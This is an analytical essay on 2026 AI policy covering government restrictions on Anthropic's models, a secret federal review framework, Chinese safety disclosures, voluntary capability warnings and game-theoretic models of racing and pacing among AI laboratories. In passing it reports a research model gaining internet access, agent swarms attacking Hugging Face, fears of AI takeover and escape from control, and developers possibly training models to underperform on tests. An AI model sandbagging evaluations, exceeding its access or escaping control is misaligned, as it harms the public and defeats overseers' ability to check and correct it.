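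In late June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for over 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on the release of future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

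After the shutdown, developers deciding whether to join the voluntary review knew that a model the government distrusted could be taken offline. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of another shutdown could have disrupted the sale.

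The episode supports Collingridge's advice about reversible decisions. The government acted within three days of the release, and the models were available again in less than three weeks. It could neither withdraw nor restore access to a model whose weights were already on other people's computers.

### The framework that the government will not publish

Officials finished the rules for the voluntary review by their 1 August deadline. They would not say what the rules contained, who had read them or when companies would start using them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the rules were still unpublished on 10 September.

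By then more than 25 organisations from the left and right had written to the White House asking for the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's reporting that the administration had shown it to selected technology companies and had mostly left out smaller companies and those that release their model weights.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the documents in August under the Freedom of Information Act, and then sued. The government produced 132 pages in September, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out almost everything of interest. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but the administration declined to produce the key documents for that request too, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information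 on AI Testing Framework*.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a little-known site, summarises the government's list of the 30 records it withheld, which total 60 pages. One is the seven-page review framework. Another is a draft executive order, which the government treats as the record of its legal authority for the review. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a covered model before its release. The government's grounds for withholding the records included national security and the confidentiality of business information.

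### Should the tests be secret?

There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do badly on them so that it passes the review with its abilities intact. A test of advanced hacking may also reveal unfixed software flaws or which attacks the NSA thinks are possible. An enemy could learn from it even without a powerful model, so the benchmark is an information hazard in Bostrom's sense.

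This argument applies to the test questions, and perhaps to the scores that count as dangerous, but it is much weaker for the rest of the framework. A foreign spy gains little from knowing how long a review lasts, which official decides, what happens to a model that does badly, or whether its developer can appeal, while the developer needs to know all of this. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, points out that companies may not even know in advance whether the classified criteria cover their models.

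Bank regulation offers a comparison. The US Federal Reserve tests whether large banks could survive a hypothetical recession, and for years it kept its mathematical models largely secret so that banks couldn't adjust their balance sheets to suit the models. Banks knew when the test would happen and the consequences of a bad result, but they still complained that they couldn't plan, and sued. In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models.

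The charge that secrecy favours large, established companies rests mainly on who saw the framework. A company that knows the rules can plan its release around a 30-day review and prepare the right evidence, while one that doesn't may have to delay. This matters most to developers that release weights, because they can't adjust a model's safeguards for everyone after release. Bot Mutiny reports that the government drew the partner lists from the AI companies' confidential customer lists, which may give a large company's customers a commercial advantage if they get a powerful model weeks before their competitors do.

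No public evidence yet shows that the framework has delayed a small developer's model or caused it to lose customers, and small developers may rarely build a model that the benchmark would cover. Secrecy also hurt one of the largest companies in June, when Anthropic had to withdraw its best models without knowing precisely why. The evidence so far better supports a simpler complaint, that outsiders can't check whether officials treat companies equally. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer for Protect Democracy, told Marcus that criteria known only to a few powerful people make corruption more likely, as well as mistakes that openness could have prevented.

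The government could publish the procedure and its legal basis while keeping the test questions secret. If it had to remove something, it could publish the rest and explain the removal, as California requires of companies. Instead, it has maintained that it cannot release any part of the 60 pages.

### What Chinese developers disclose

Since 2023, China has required companies to submit a security assessment before offering many kinds of generative AI service to the public. A common objection to disclosure rules among American companies, that their Chinese competitors face nothing similar, is therefore only partly true. The assessments give Chinese regulators information that the public does not have, but the reviews have dealt largely with illegal and politically sensitive content, and much less with catastrophic risks.

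Chinese companies have published little about those risks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a column about China's AI industry, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. The developers published a safety report with only 3.6% of them, or about 31. She thinks that this is now changing, and gives several examples from late 2026:

| Company | Model | What it did |
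|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Hy4 | Published an 81-page report that included outside tests for severe risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Commissioned an outside assessment of whether the model could escape human control |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced the model's hacking ability |
| Zhipu | GLM 5.3 | Reviewed the model's security, then released the weights in stages |
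| Alibaba | Its latest flagship | Added safeguards and kept the more powerful version closed |

Only Tencent's report is clearly a disclosure of the kind that SB 53 requires. DeepSeek's assessment is a notable step because the company's technical papers have said far more about how it trains models than about the models' risks. Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba mainly changed their products. Alibaba's closed version also leaves outsiders knowing less, since they can't examine it as they could a model with public weights.

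Public weights are a form of transparency that doesn't depend on the company's honesty. Thorbecke describes how a safety laboratory in Shanghai tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could let a model escape control. Researchers could not have examined a closed model so thoroughly without its developer's help. But anyone can download an open model before researchers find something alarming in it.

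The Chinese government is also paying more attention to these risks. The new edition of its AI safety framework, published in September 2026, covers loss of control, and officials have announced plans for a law on the whole life cycle of AI. Thorbecke suggests that the Communist Party has a selfish reason to take this seriously, since it has little desire for machines it can't control. This seems plausible, though it is a better reason to expect Chinese officials to supervise AI than to share what they learn with Washington.

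## Safety warnings that also inform rivals, 2026

Developers sometimes publish warnings that no law requires, to alert people who can defend against a dangerous ability. Their rivals see these warnings too. Anthropic and OpenAI published two important warnings of this kind in 2026. Between the two warnings, a rumour about a mathematical proof showed how quickly a laboratory can respond to news of a rival's progress.

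### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The programme of the same name was set up to let defenders use the model before attackers had anything like it.

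Anthropic told the public about three flaws that programmers had already fixed. For many of the unfixed flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets Anthropic prove later that it knew about it. It gave the maintainers of the affected software the details they needed to repair it. About 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access to the model, and many had been using it for weeks before the announcement. Anthropic also discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials.

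Rivals learned what the public did, including test scores well above those of Anthropic's next-best model. Google, which makes the competing Gemini models, learned more because it was one of the partners.

Two weeks later, Ding reports, Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing" in an interview for Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). Outside testing supports the warning itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a clear improvement on earlier models, especially in multi-step attacks. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in writing code that exploits a known flaw. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.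 These findings do not fully rebut Altman's charge, because a true warning can also be good marketing.

On 14 April, after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives vetted security specialists access to its models' hacking abilities. The expansion was not necessarily a response, since the programme had been running since February. Giving more defenders access is also different from releasing the next model sooner, and Ding concludes that the public record cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic also published test scores with its warning, so even a clear reaction from OpenAI would not show whether the warning or the scores had caused it.

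In September OpenAI said it would at first give only trusted testers access to the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic's example may have encouraged this, but OpenAI had its own reason, having found that Astra reached a "critical" level of hacking ability.

### A rumour about a proof

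The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit, was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts that on 1 September the company's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the seven. The company began work on all the open problems the same day. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working together, proved within 88 hours that the flow can break down.

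Executives said the proof cost millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Altman said OpenAI had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was "curious if ours could do it too."

The rumour was exaggerated. OpenAI later traced it to Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. They had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, which is not one of the seven. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof, so it had raced to match a result they did not have.

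This is the clearest public example of a laboratory responding to news of a rival's progress, but the news was not a safety warning and did not confirm any danger. OpenAI had started training a much stronger model four days earlier and might soon have tried it on famous problems anyway. It moved computing power to a mathematics test, which is different from releasing a model sooner or cutting safety work, and it said it had kept its usual safeguards.

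Buckmaster also questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from drafts that he and Alpöge had typed into Codex. OpenAI denied looking at their work but couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, which would mean it had received more than a rumour.

Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares the episode to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw in a program can now be enough for an attacker to find it using AI agents. When Bostrom described this kind of hazard in 2011, rivals needed skilled people to search. AI agents can now do much of that work, so a vague announcement helps rivals more than it used to.

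### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

| Audience | What it learned |
|---|---|
| US government | The weaknesses themselves, before the public knew of them |
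| Public | Weaknesses exist, pose no immediate threat, and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards |
| Organisations that use encryption | They should move to the newer standards quickly |
| Rivals | The same as the public, but not which algorithms are weak, how the models found the weaknesses, or exactly when |

The companies could withhold this much because defenders can replace old encryption without knowing where the flaw is, whereas someone repairing a web browser has to know. But without the details, an organisation that can't replace everything at once doesn't know where to start. The secrecy also left outsiders unable to judge between two official descriptions. On 2 December three federal agencies announced that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, one of the three, separately called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems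 that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

Keeping the dates secret mainly prevents rivals from estimating how long ago the companies' models became this capable. But rivals did learn that AI can find such weaknesses and that two teams managed it separately, which suggests that a third could. The companies pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs." Nobody can yet say how rivals have responded, and a laboratory that has started looking for the same weaknesses has good reason to keep quiet about it.

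### When to warn and when to chase

The race models from 2013 to 2023 impose secrecy or openness on everyone, while Ding's model, from November 2026, lets a laboratory choose. Laboratory A tests its AI and, if it finds proof of a dangerous ability, can warn the public or stay silent. It can't fake the proof, and its warning contains no test scores or methods. If it warns, defenders take precautions. Laboratory B sees whether A has warned, then keeps to its planned pace or speeds up, for example by bringing forward a training run.

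B would most like to know whether A is "advanced", meaning that A has reached a milestone but B still has a chance of catching up. In Ding's worked example, A finds proof of danger one time in five. A has a 70% chance of being advanced if it has found proof, and a 10% chance otherwise. Speeding up adds 10 to B's payoff if A is advanced and nothing if it isn't. It also reduces B's payoff by 3, and by another 3 if the danger is real, because an accident would hurt B too.

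Before any news, B puts the chance that A is advanced at 22% and expects to lose 1.4 by speeding up. If B heard about a dangerous finding picked at random, that chance would rise to 70%, and B would expect to gain 7 − 6 = 1 by speeding up. B would break even at 60%. The confirmed danger makes B more cautious, but the news about A's progress has a larger effect.

However, A chooses which findings to publish, so B does not see a random sample. Publishing a warning gives A a benefit b, made up of a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt A, plus any outside reward such as publicity or a subsidy. Preparing the warning uses up resources worth anywhere from 0 to 12, with every value equally likely. When B speeds up, A loses 3 if it is advanced but only 1 if it isn't, because an advanced laboratory has a valuable lead to protect. Advanced laboratories therefore withhold more of their findings.

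Suppose b is 4. If B sped up after every warning, an advanced laboratory would warn only when its cost was below 4 − 3 = 1, or one time in twelve. A less advanced one would warn when its cost was below 3, or one time in four. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, too few to justify B's effort. If B never sped up, both kinds would warn equally often and 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, enough to make speeding up worthwhile.

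In equilibrium, B speeds up after 60.6% of warnings. Among laboratories with proof, advanced ones then warn 18% of the time and the others 28%. Exactly 60% of warnings therefore come from advanced laboratories, so B has no reason to change how often it speeds up. If a warning would cost 3 to prepare, a laboratory with the same evidence publishes it when behind and suppresses it when ahead.

If b rises, warning becomes worthwhile for more of the advanced laboratories. That would push their share of warnings above 60%, so B speeds up more often, until enough of them are deterred from warning to return the share to 60%. A bigger reward therefore produces more warnings and makes B more likely to speed up after each one. An official who checked only whether the warnings were still accurate and still came from the same mix of laboratories would see no change. In a version where rivals differ in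 how much speeding up costs them, the advanced laboratories' share does rise, but by less than it would if rivals didn't react.

Each warning lowers the risk of an accident by 3 percentage points, because defenders take precautions, but the risk rises by 4 points if B speeds up. A warning therefore lowers the risk on average if B speeds up less than 75% of the time.

| Benefit of warning to A (b) | Projects that lead to a warning | Warnings after which B speeds up | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
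|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 0.8% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 (lowest risk) | 2.6% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 4.2% | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 7.7% | 100% | +0.077 |

At b = 4, the average warning lowers the risk by about 0.58 points, and 4.2% of projects lead to one, so warnings reduce the overall risk by 0.024 points. At b = 7, B speeds up after every warning, and each warning raises the risk by 1 point. The overall effects are small next to the total accident risk, which is 3.6% in the example if nobody warns. Whether warnings raise or lower the risk is more interesting than by how much, but this also depends on the numbers chosen. If pursuit added less than 3 points of risk instead of 4, no reward would be high enough to make warnings harmful.

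Ding proves that voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident when the laboratory gets no outside reward for them. The laboratory spends resources preparing a warning and loses when rivals chase it. Its only benefit is a lower chance of an accident, so it wouldn't warn unless it expected that chance to fall. But it warns too rarely, because it ignores the harm an accident would do to others. A modest reward can correct this.

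Publicity is an outside reward, so Altman's complaint has more force than he may have intended. If Anthropic expected its announcement to win customers, its willingness to warn no longer proves that the warning made everyone safer. That motive doesn't show that the warning did harm either, and the thousands of flaws that partners found suggest a large benefit. Willingness to warn also fails to prove that everyone is safer if the warning protects the laboratory's own users while the resulting race endangers people whose losses the laboratory ignores.

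Nobody has tested the model on data, and Ding's example uses invented numbers. A test would have to compare what a rival did after a warning with what it had already planned, and count the findings that laboratories kept to themselves. Companies rarely disclose their plans or how many findings they withhold. Ding suggests that an overseer could keep confidential logs of all dangerous test results, which would at least show how often laboratories stay silent and whether advanced ones do so more often.

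### When news of progress discourages a rival

Some economists have found the opposite effect in patent races. According to Ding's summary, Kocourek and Kováč's *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (2026) works out when a firm can discourage a rival from continuing research by revealing a breakthrough. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) study milestones that show both that a project is feasible and that the firm's lead has grown. They find that firms disclose a milestone when it discourages rivals more than it encourages them.

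Which of the two results occurs depends on whether the rival can still catch up. Suppose B is competing for a market worth 100, and speeding up costs it 6. If A is narrowly ahead and speeding up would raise B's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, B's expected gain is 10, more than the cost, so it speeds up. If A is so far ahead that speeding up would add only 1 point, the expected gain is 1, so B doesn't speed up. In that case, learning how advanced A is discourages B from speeding up, so the most advanced laboratories have the most reason to speak.

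The leading AI companies mostly seem to be close enough to catch up with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in cryptography, and OpenAI took less than a week to solve a problem it thought its rivals had already solved. Ding's result therefore seems to apply better to these companies. A warning that speeds up one of them might still discourage a smaller laboratory that lacks the computing power to compete.

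A laboratory might also try to look impossible to catch, but that can backfire, as Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles did.

*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) shows that a rival can also respond by changing its methods. In the paper's model, two firms, A and B, can each build a product with existing technology or look for a better one first. Suppose that building the product takes six years on average with the existing technology, while the better one takes an average of two and a half years to find and two more to build the product with. Both firms start by looking for the better technology. If B then learns that A has found it, B has a 25% chance of winning if it switches at once to the existing technology, but only 22% if it keeps looking. B therefore gives up the search and uses the existing technology.

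Kim and Poggi's model does not include accidents. But if the better technology were also the safer one, news of a rival's breakthrough could push a laboratory towards the more dangerous route even if its spending did not rise.

Patents give firms a reason to disclose discoveries, because they can license a patented discovery to a rival. Kim and Poggi find that firms still keep discoveries secret if the prize is very large and a rival that has made the same discovery could probably keep using it despite the patent. Many people in AI expect an enormous prize for the winner, which would make the secrecy of recent years unsurprising even without safety concerns.

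### Warning defenders in confidence

A could try to resolve its difficulty by warning defenders without letting B find out. Ding adds a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders, so a report sent through it lowers the risk by 2 percentage points instead of 3. At b = 4, a confidential report is worth 3.75 to A.

An advanced laboratory that uses the channel gives up 0.25 but avoids any chance of losing 3 to a pursuing rival. Using the channel and warning publicly are equally good for it if B speeds up after 0.25/3, or 8.3%, of public warnings. If B did so more often, every advanced laboratory would report in confidence, public warnings would come only from less advanced laboratories, and B would have no reason to speed up. So pursuit falls from 60.6% of public warnings to 8.3%, even though advanced laboratories still issue 60% of these warnings.

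The next table compares this arrangement with others. Ding calculates the results for public warnings alone and for both channels together. The other results follow from his formulas and numbers.

| Arrangement (outside reward as at b = 4) | Public warnings after which B speeds up | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary public warnings | 60.6% | −0.024 |
| Voluntary confidential reports | None published | −0.125 |
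| Both channels, voluntary | 8.3% | −0.159 |
| Compulsory publication of every dangerous finding | 100% | +0.200 |
| Compulsory confidential reports | None published | −0.400 |

Compulsory publication does worst because laboratories can no longer hide their findings. B knows that 70% of the warnings come from advanced laboratories, so it always speeds up. Compulsory confidential reporting does best, which gives some support to the existing laws that require developers to report certain incidents and risks only to officials. However, the table assumes that laboratories would test as thoroughly as before, and compulsory reporting may discourage them from doing so.

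The figures also depend on confidential reports never leaking. In the example with both channels, only advanced laboratories report in confidence, so a rival that hears of such a report knows that the sender is ahead, and speeds up. If 10% of confidential reports leaked, pursuit after a public warning would rise from 8.3% to 18.3%, and risk would fall by 0.127 points instead of 0.159, still more than five times the benefit of public warnings alone. Compulsory reporting would make leaks less revealing, because less advanced laboratories would report too.

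O'Brien and colleagues had already proposed institutions for this purpose in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Developers would give early warning of dangerous abilities in advanced AI by reporting them in confidence. Ding's results support the idea, but the three episodes of 2026 suggest that it would work much better for some dangers than for others.

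Private warnings suit dangers that a few organisations can fix for everyone. The first 50 or so partners in Project Glasswing could protect many people because they maintain software used worldwide. *The Oracle's Gambit* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public could use Mythos Preview. But too many organisations have to replace their own encryption for anyone to tell them all in confidence. In that case, a private report can at most give the government time to prepare a public warning.

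Some defenders are also competitors. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were all partners in Glasswing and all develop AI models, and Google needed to know about flaws in its own browser. A coordinator could describe each flaw to defenders without identifying the laboratory or the model that found it. This would reveal less to rivals than Glasswing did, but defenders could not search their own code with the model, which is how they found most of those 10,000 flaws.

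Confidentiality also gains less time than it used to. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. *The Oracle's Gambit* explains that this works only if attackers don't find the flaw on their own and need a while to work it out from the published fix. AI makes both conditions less likely to hold. Working out a flaw from its fix once took days or weeks and can now take hours. A coordinator that took a month to decide whom to tell could use up most of the advantage.

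Developers would also have to trust whoever ran the system. A government might want to keep some flaws secret for its own hacking, or might punish the company that reported a problem. Other developers will have noticed what happened to Fable 5 after Amazon's report in June. In December, by contrast, the government used what the companies told it to warn the public. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over projects like Glasswing. Such a body might be easier to trust, but spies would have good reason to break into it because it would hold details of many of the world's most dangerous unfixed flaws.

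## Slowing down together when rivals are partly hidden, 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange at the start of *Racing to Ruin* and try to explain why an enforceable agreement is so hard to reach. Both men described themselves as willing to go carefully if they could be sure their rivals would too, like players in a stag hunt.

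### The calls for pacing

Pacing means holding the development of AI capabilities to a speed that safety work can match. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. By mid-September, 1,386 people had signed. They wanted the option to slow down because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone and nobody has a way to slow everyone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines said he signed because the statement helps to create common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it and knows that the others know it, and the players in a stag hunt lack such knowledge.

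The think tank IFP found the word "pacing" in the statement vague and proposed a conditional version. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous, and a company that crossed that line would have an incentive to move people and computers to safety research or to spreading existing AI. Progress paced this way could still be much faster than today's.

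In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for an immediate slowdown. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about controlling stronger ones, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

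His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so they can check that it keeps its safety commitments. Then companies in democratic countries agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, those governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026).

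Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that the industry should not police itself. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would let a citizens' assembly independent of both laboratories and governments decide the pace of development. That might produce a more legitimate limit, but someone would still have to check whether companies obeyed it.

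The White House chose a milder approach. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

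### An eleven-day stop

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November. A rival that relied on this account would have learned of the pause at least a month after it ended. Rivals may have heard sooner from OpenAI's staff or journalists.

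A company can shorten this detection lag by announcing a stop. According to Axios, OpenAI did this on 18 August, when it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. But rivals then have only the company's word, which they can't confirm by watching its products.

OpenAI's September pause provides little evidence about whether rivals would reciprocate. It was probably too short for them to respond, and OpenAI had stopped to fix a problem of its own, resuming once it had cut its frontier training off from the live internet.

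### How far a race goes when everyone can see

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance at the same steady speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as the leading technology advances, and disappears only when both have stopped. The firm that stops first keeps earning from what it has built, but earns less as its rival pulls ahead.

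Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race can't go past a certain ceiling. At the ceiling, the risk of advancing outweighs the profit even for a firm whose rival has stopped. Neither firm wants to continue from there, and either can end the race by stopping, because it knows its rival will see this and stop too.

In one of their examples, the prize the firms compete for grows at a rate of 0.3 as a firm's technology advances, and the more advanced firm gets a larger share. When the two firms are level, moving ahead increases a firm's share at a rate of 0.5, so its profits grow at 0.8 in total. The rate of disaster is 0.2e^(0.4t), where t is the technology level. It reaches 0.8 at t = ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.5, which is the ceiling.

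The stopping point also has a floor, which is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. Competition can't make the race end sooner than that. A firm without a rival already has most of the market, so it gains less by advancing. Its profits grow at 0.3 + 1/(eᵗ + 1), which equals the rate of disaster when t is about 1.9.

The firms would do best to stop together well before the floor. If both advance, neither takes share from the other, so each gains only the 0.3 from the larger prize. After t = 1.0, the risk outweighs this gain. Adding up the risk along the way gives the chance of a disaster before the race ends.

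| Where the race ends | Level of technology | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best common stopping point for the two firms | 1.0 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.9 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 78% |

In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh plot for these values, both firms reach the ceiling. Perfect information therefore limits the race but doesn't make it safe. The firms accept such a high risk because they consider only their own profits, which grow quickly if they survive.

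### Waiting for the other firm to stop

Stopping is riskier for a firm if its rival doesn't find out for some time. Until then, the rival keeps advancing, which takes profits from the firm that stopped and prolongs the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh's next example starts beyond the ceiling, where both firms would like to stop together. If we take their unit of time as a year, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by 25% a year. Racing leads to disaster after an average of one year, and firms discount future profits at 10% a year. Stopping together is worth ten years of current profits to each firm, while racing until disaster is worth about 1.2 years. Stopping alone is worth only 0.7 years if the rival never notices.

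Both firms can keep racing forever, with neither gaining by stopping first, if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to reach the rival. With a 15-year lag, the rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of finding out before a disaster, but stopping together is so much better than racing that even this chance makes stopping worthwhile. The 15-year limit depends on the invented numbers, but a lag of weeks or months, like the one for OpenAI's September pause, would not by itself keep these two firms racing.

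Short lags cause a different problem, because each firm would rather stop second and have a small lead when the race ends. In the example, this lead is worth about 7.5 years of current profits for each year of lag, and each extra year of racing costs each firm about the same amount. The two balance if each firm expects the other to hold out for roughly one more lag. If news takes a month, each firm holds out for about a month on average. Even a short stand-off is dangerous, because every extra month of racing carries an 8% risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that the race goes past the ceiling by an amount similar to the lag if detection is fast enough.

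### Doubting that the rival would ever stop

Faster detection can make an agreement harder to keep if a firm thinks its rival may be irrational and never stop.

Two firms might agree to stop on a certain date, but each is then tempted to keep going until it hears that the other has stopped. If that news takes years to arrive, continuing for that long is very dangerous, so a firm may prefer to stop as agreed. If the news takes months, continuing is less dangerous, so a firm may wait instead, and if both wait, neither stops.

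A firm could also stop first and hope that its rival follows. Faster news helps because a willing rival follows sooner. But as news gets faster, it can make an agreed stop fail before it makes stopping first worthwhile. The table uses the numbers from the last example and assumes that each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop.

| Average detection lag | What can happen if both firms are in fact willing to stop |
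|---|---|
| 3 years | They stop together, or race until disaster |
| 1 year | They always race until disaster |
| 6 months | The chance of racing until disaster is at most 90% |
| 1 month | The chance of racing until disaster is at most 38% |

Faster detection ruins an agreed stop only within a narrow range of beliefs. In the example, each firm must put the chance that its rival is willing to stop at between about 7% and 12%. If each thinks the chance is 50% and news takes a month to arrive, two willing firms have at most a 0.3% chance of racing until disaster. But monitoring does nothing about a rival that is unwilling to stop, which is the main remaining danger when the chance is 50%.

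Remarks like those of Hassabis and Amodei might make rivals think the two men are more likely to be willing to stop, but such remarks are easy to make. Anthropic's view, as quoted by Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

### Slowing down without stopping for good

AI companies are more likely to slow down or pause than to give up development forever. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. In the model, there is no risk as long as the most advanced AI stays within what safety research can handle. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety research does.

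This example applies Fudenberg and Koh's rules to invented numbers. Suppose safety research moves at half the speed of unrestrained AI development. A firm's own full-speed progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's full-speed progress lowers them at a rate of 45% a year. Firms discount future profits at 10% a year.

If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow 2.5 percentage points a year faster. They race if getting ahead of safety research adds less than 2.5% a year to the risk of disaster, because racing together is then more profitable than pacing together.

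When the risk is above 2.5%, both firms prefer to pace together. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up half of its 50% growth, or 25 points a year. If the risk is between 2.5% and 25%, the firms can therefore end up either pacing or racing. Each firm will pace if it expects that its rival will pace too, and that the rival will race if the firm breaks the arrangement. Once the risk is above 25%, a leading firm gains by slowing down even if its rival doesn't, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

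Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms give up less growth. If safety research moved at 90% of full speed, the two limits would fall to 0.5% and 5%.

Firms may choose to race even when the risk is far too high for everyone else. If the risk of disaster were 2% a year, these firms would race, despite an 18% chance of disaster over ten years. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms would be more willing to pace if they also counted the harm to society. Regulation is the obvious way to make firms count that harm.

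### The temptation of a hidden sprint

So far, each firm could see the other's progress. Now suppose that a new model stays hidden for six months before deployment. A firm could promise to slow down but secretly develop at full speed. By the time its rival noticed, the firm would have a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. The rival could then switch to full speed, but it could not catch up, because both firms would be moving at the same speed.

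The temptation grows as this deployment lag gets longer. The next table gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive in the example, calculated with Fudenberg and Koh's formula.

| Yearly risk from getting ahead of safety research | If nothing is hidden | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Firms race | None |
| 3% | Firms may pace or race | 3.5 months |
| 5% | Firms may pace or race | 16 months |
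| 10% | Firms may pace or race | 3.8 years |
| Above 25% | Firms pace | Any |

A six-month lag, which is roughly how far ahead the companies' internal models seem to be, modestly raises the risk needed for pacing, from 2.5% to about 3.4% a year. Shortening the lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because Fudenberg and Koh find that at every lag there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race.

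Their theoretical model assumes that a hidden AI model earns nothing and endangers nobody until its developer deploys it. Neither was true in 2026. Companies used their internal AI models to speed up research, which makes a hidden sprint more valuable than the theory implies. Unreleased AI models also attacked Hugging Face, so a firm that sprints may run into danger before it earns anything. These two errors skew the value of sprinting in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which is larger.

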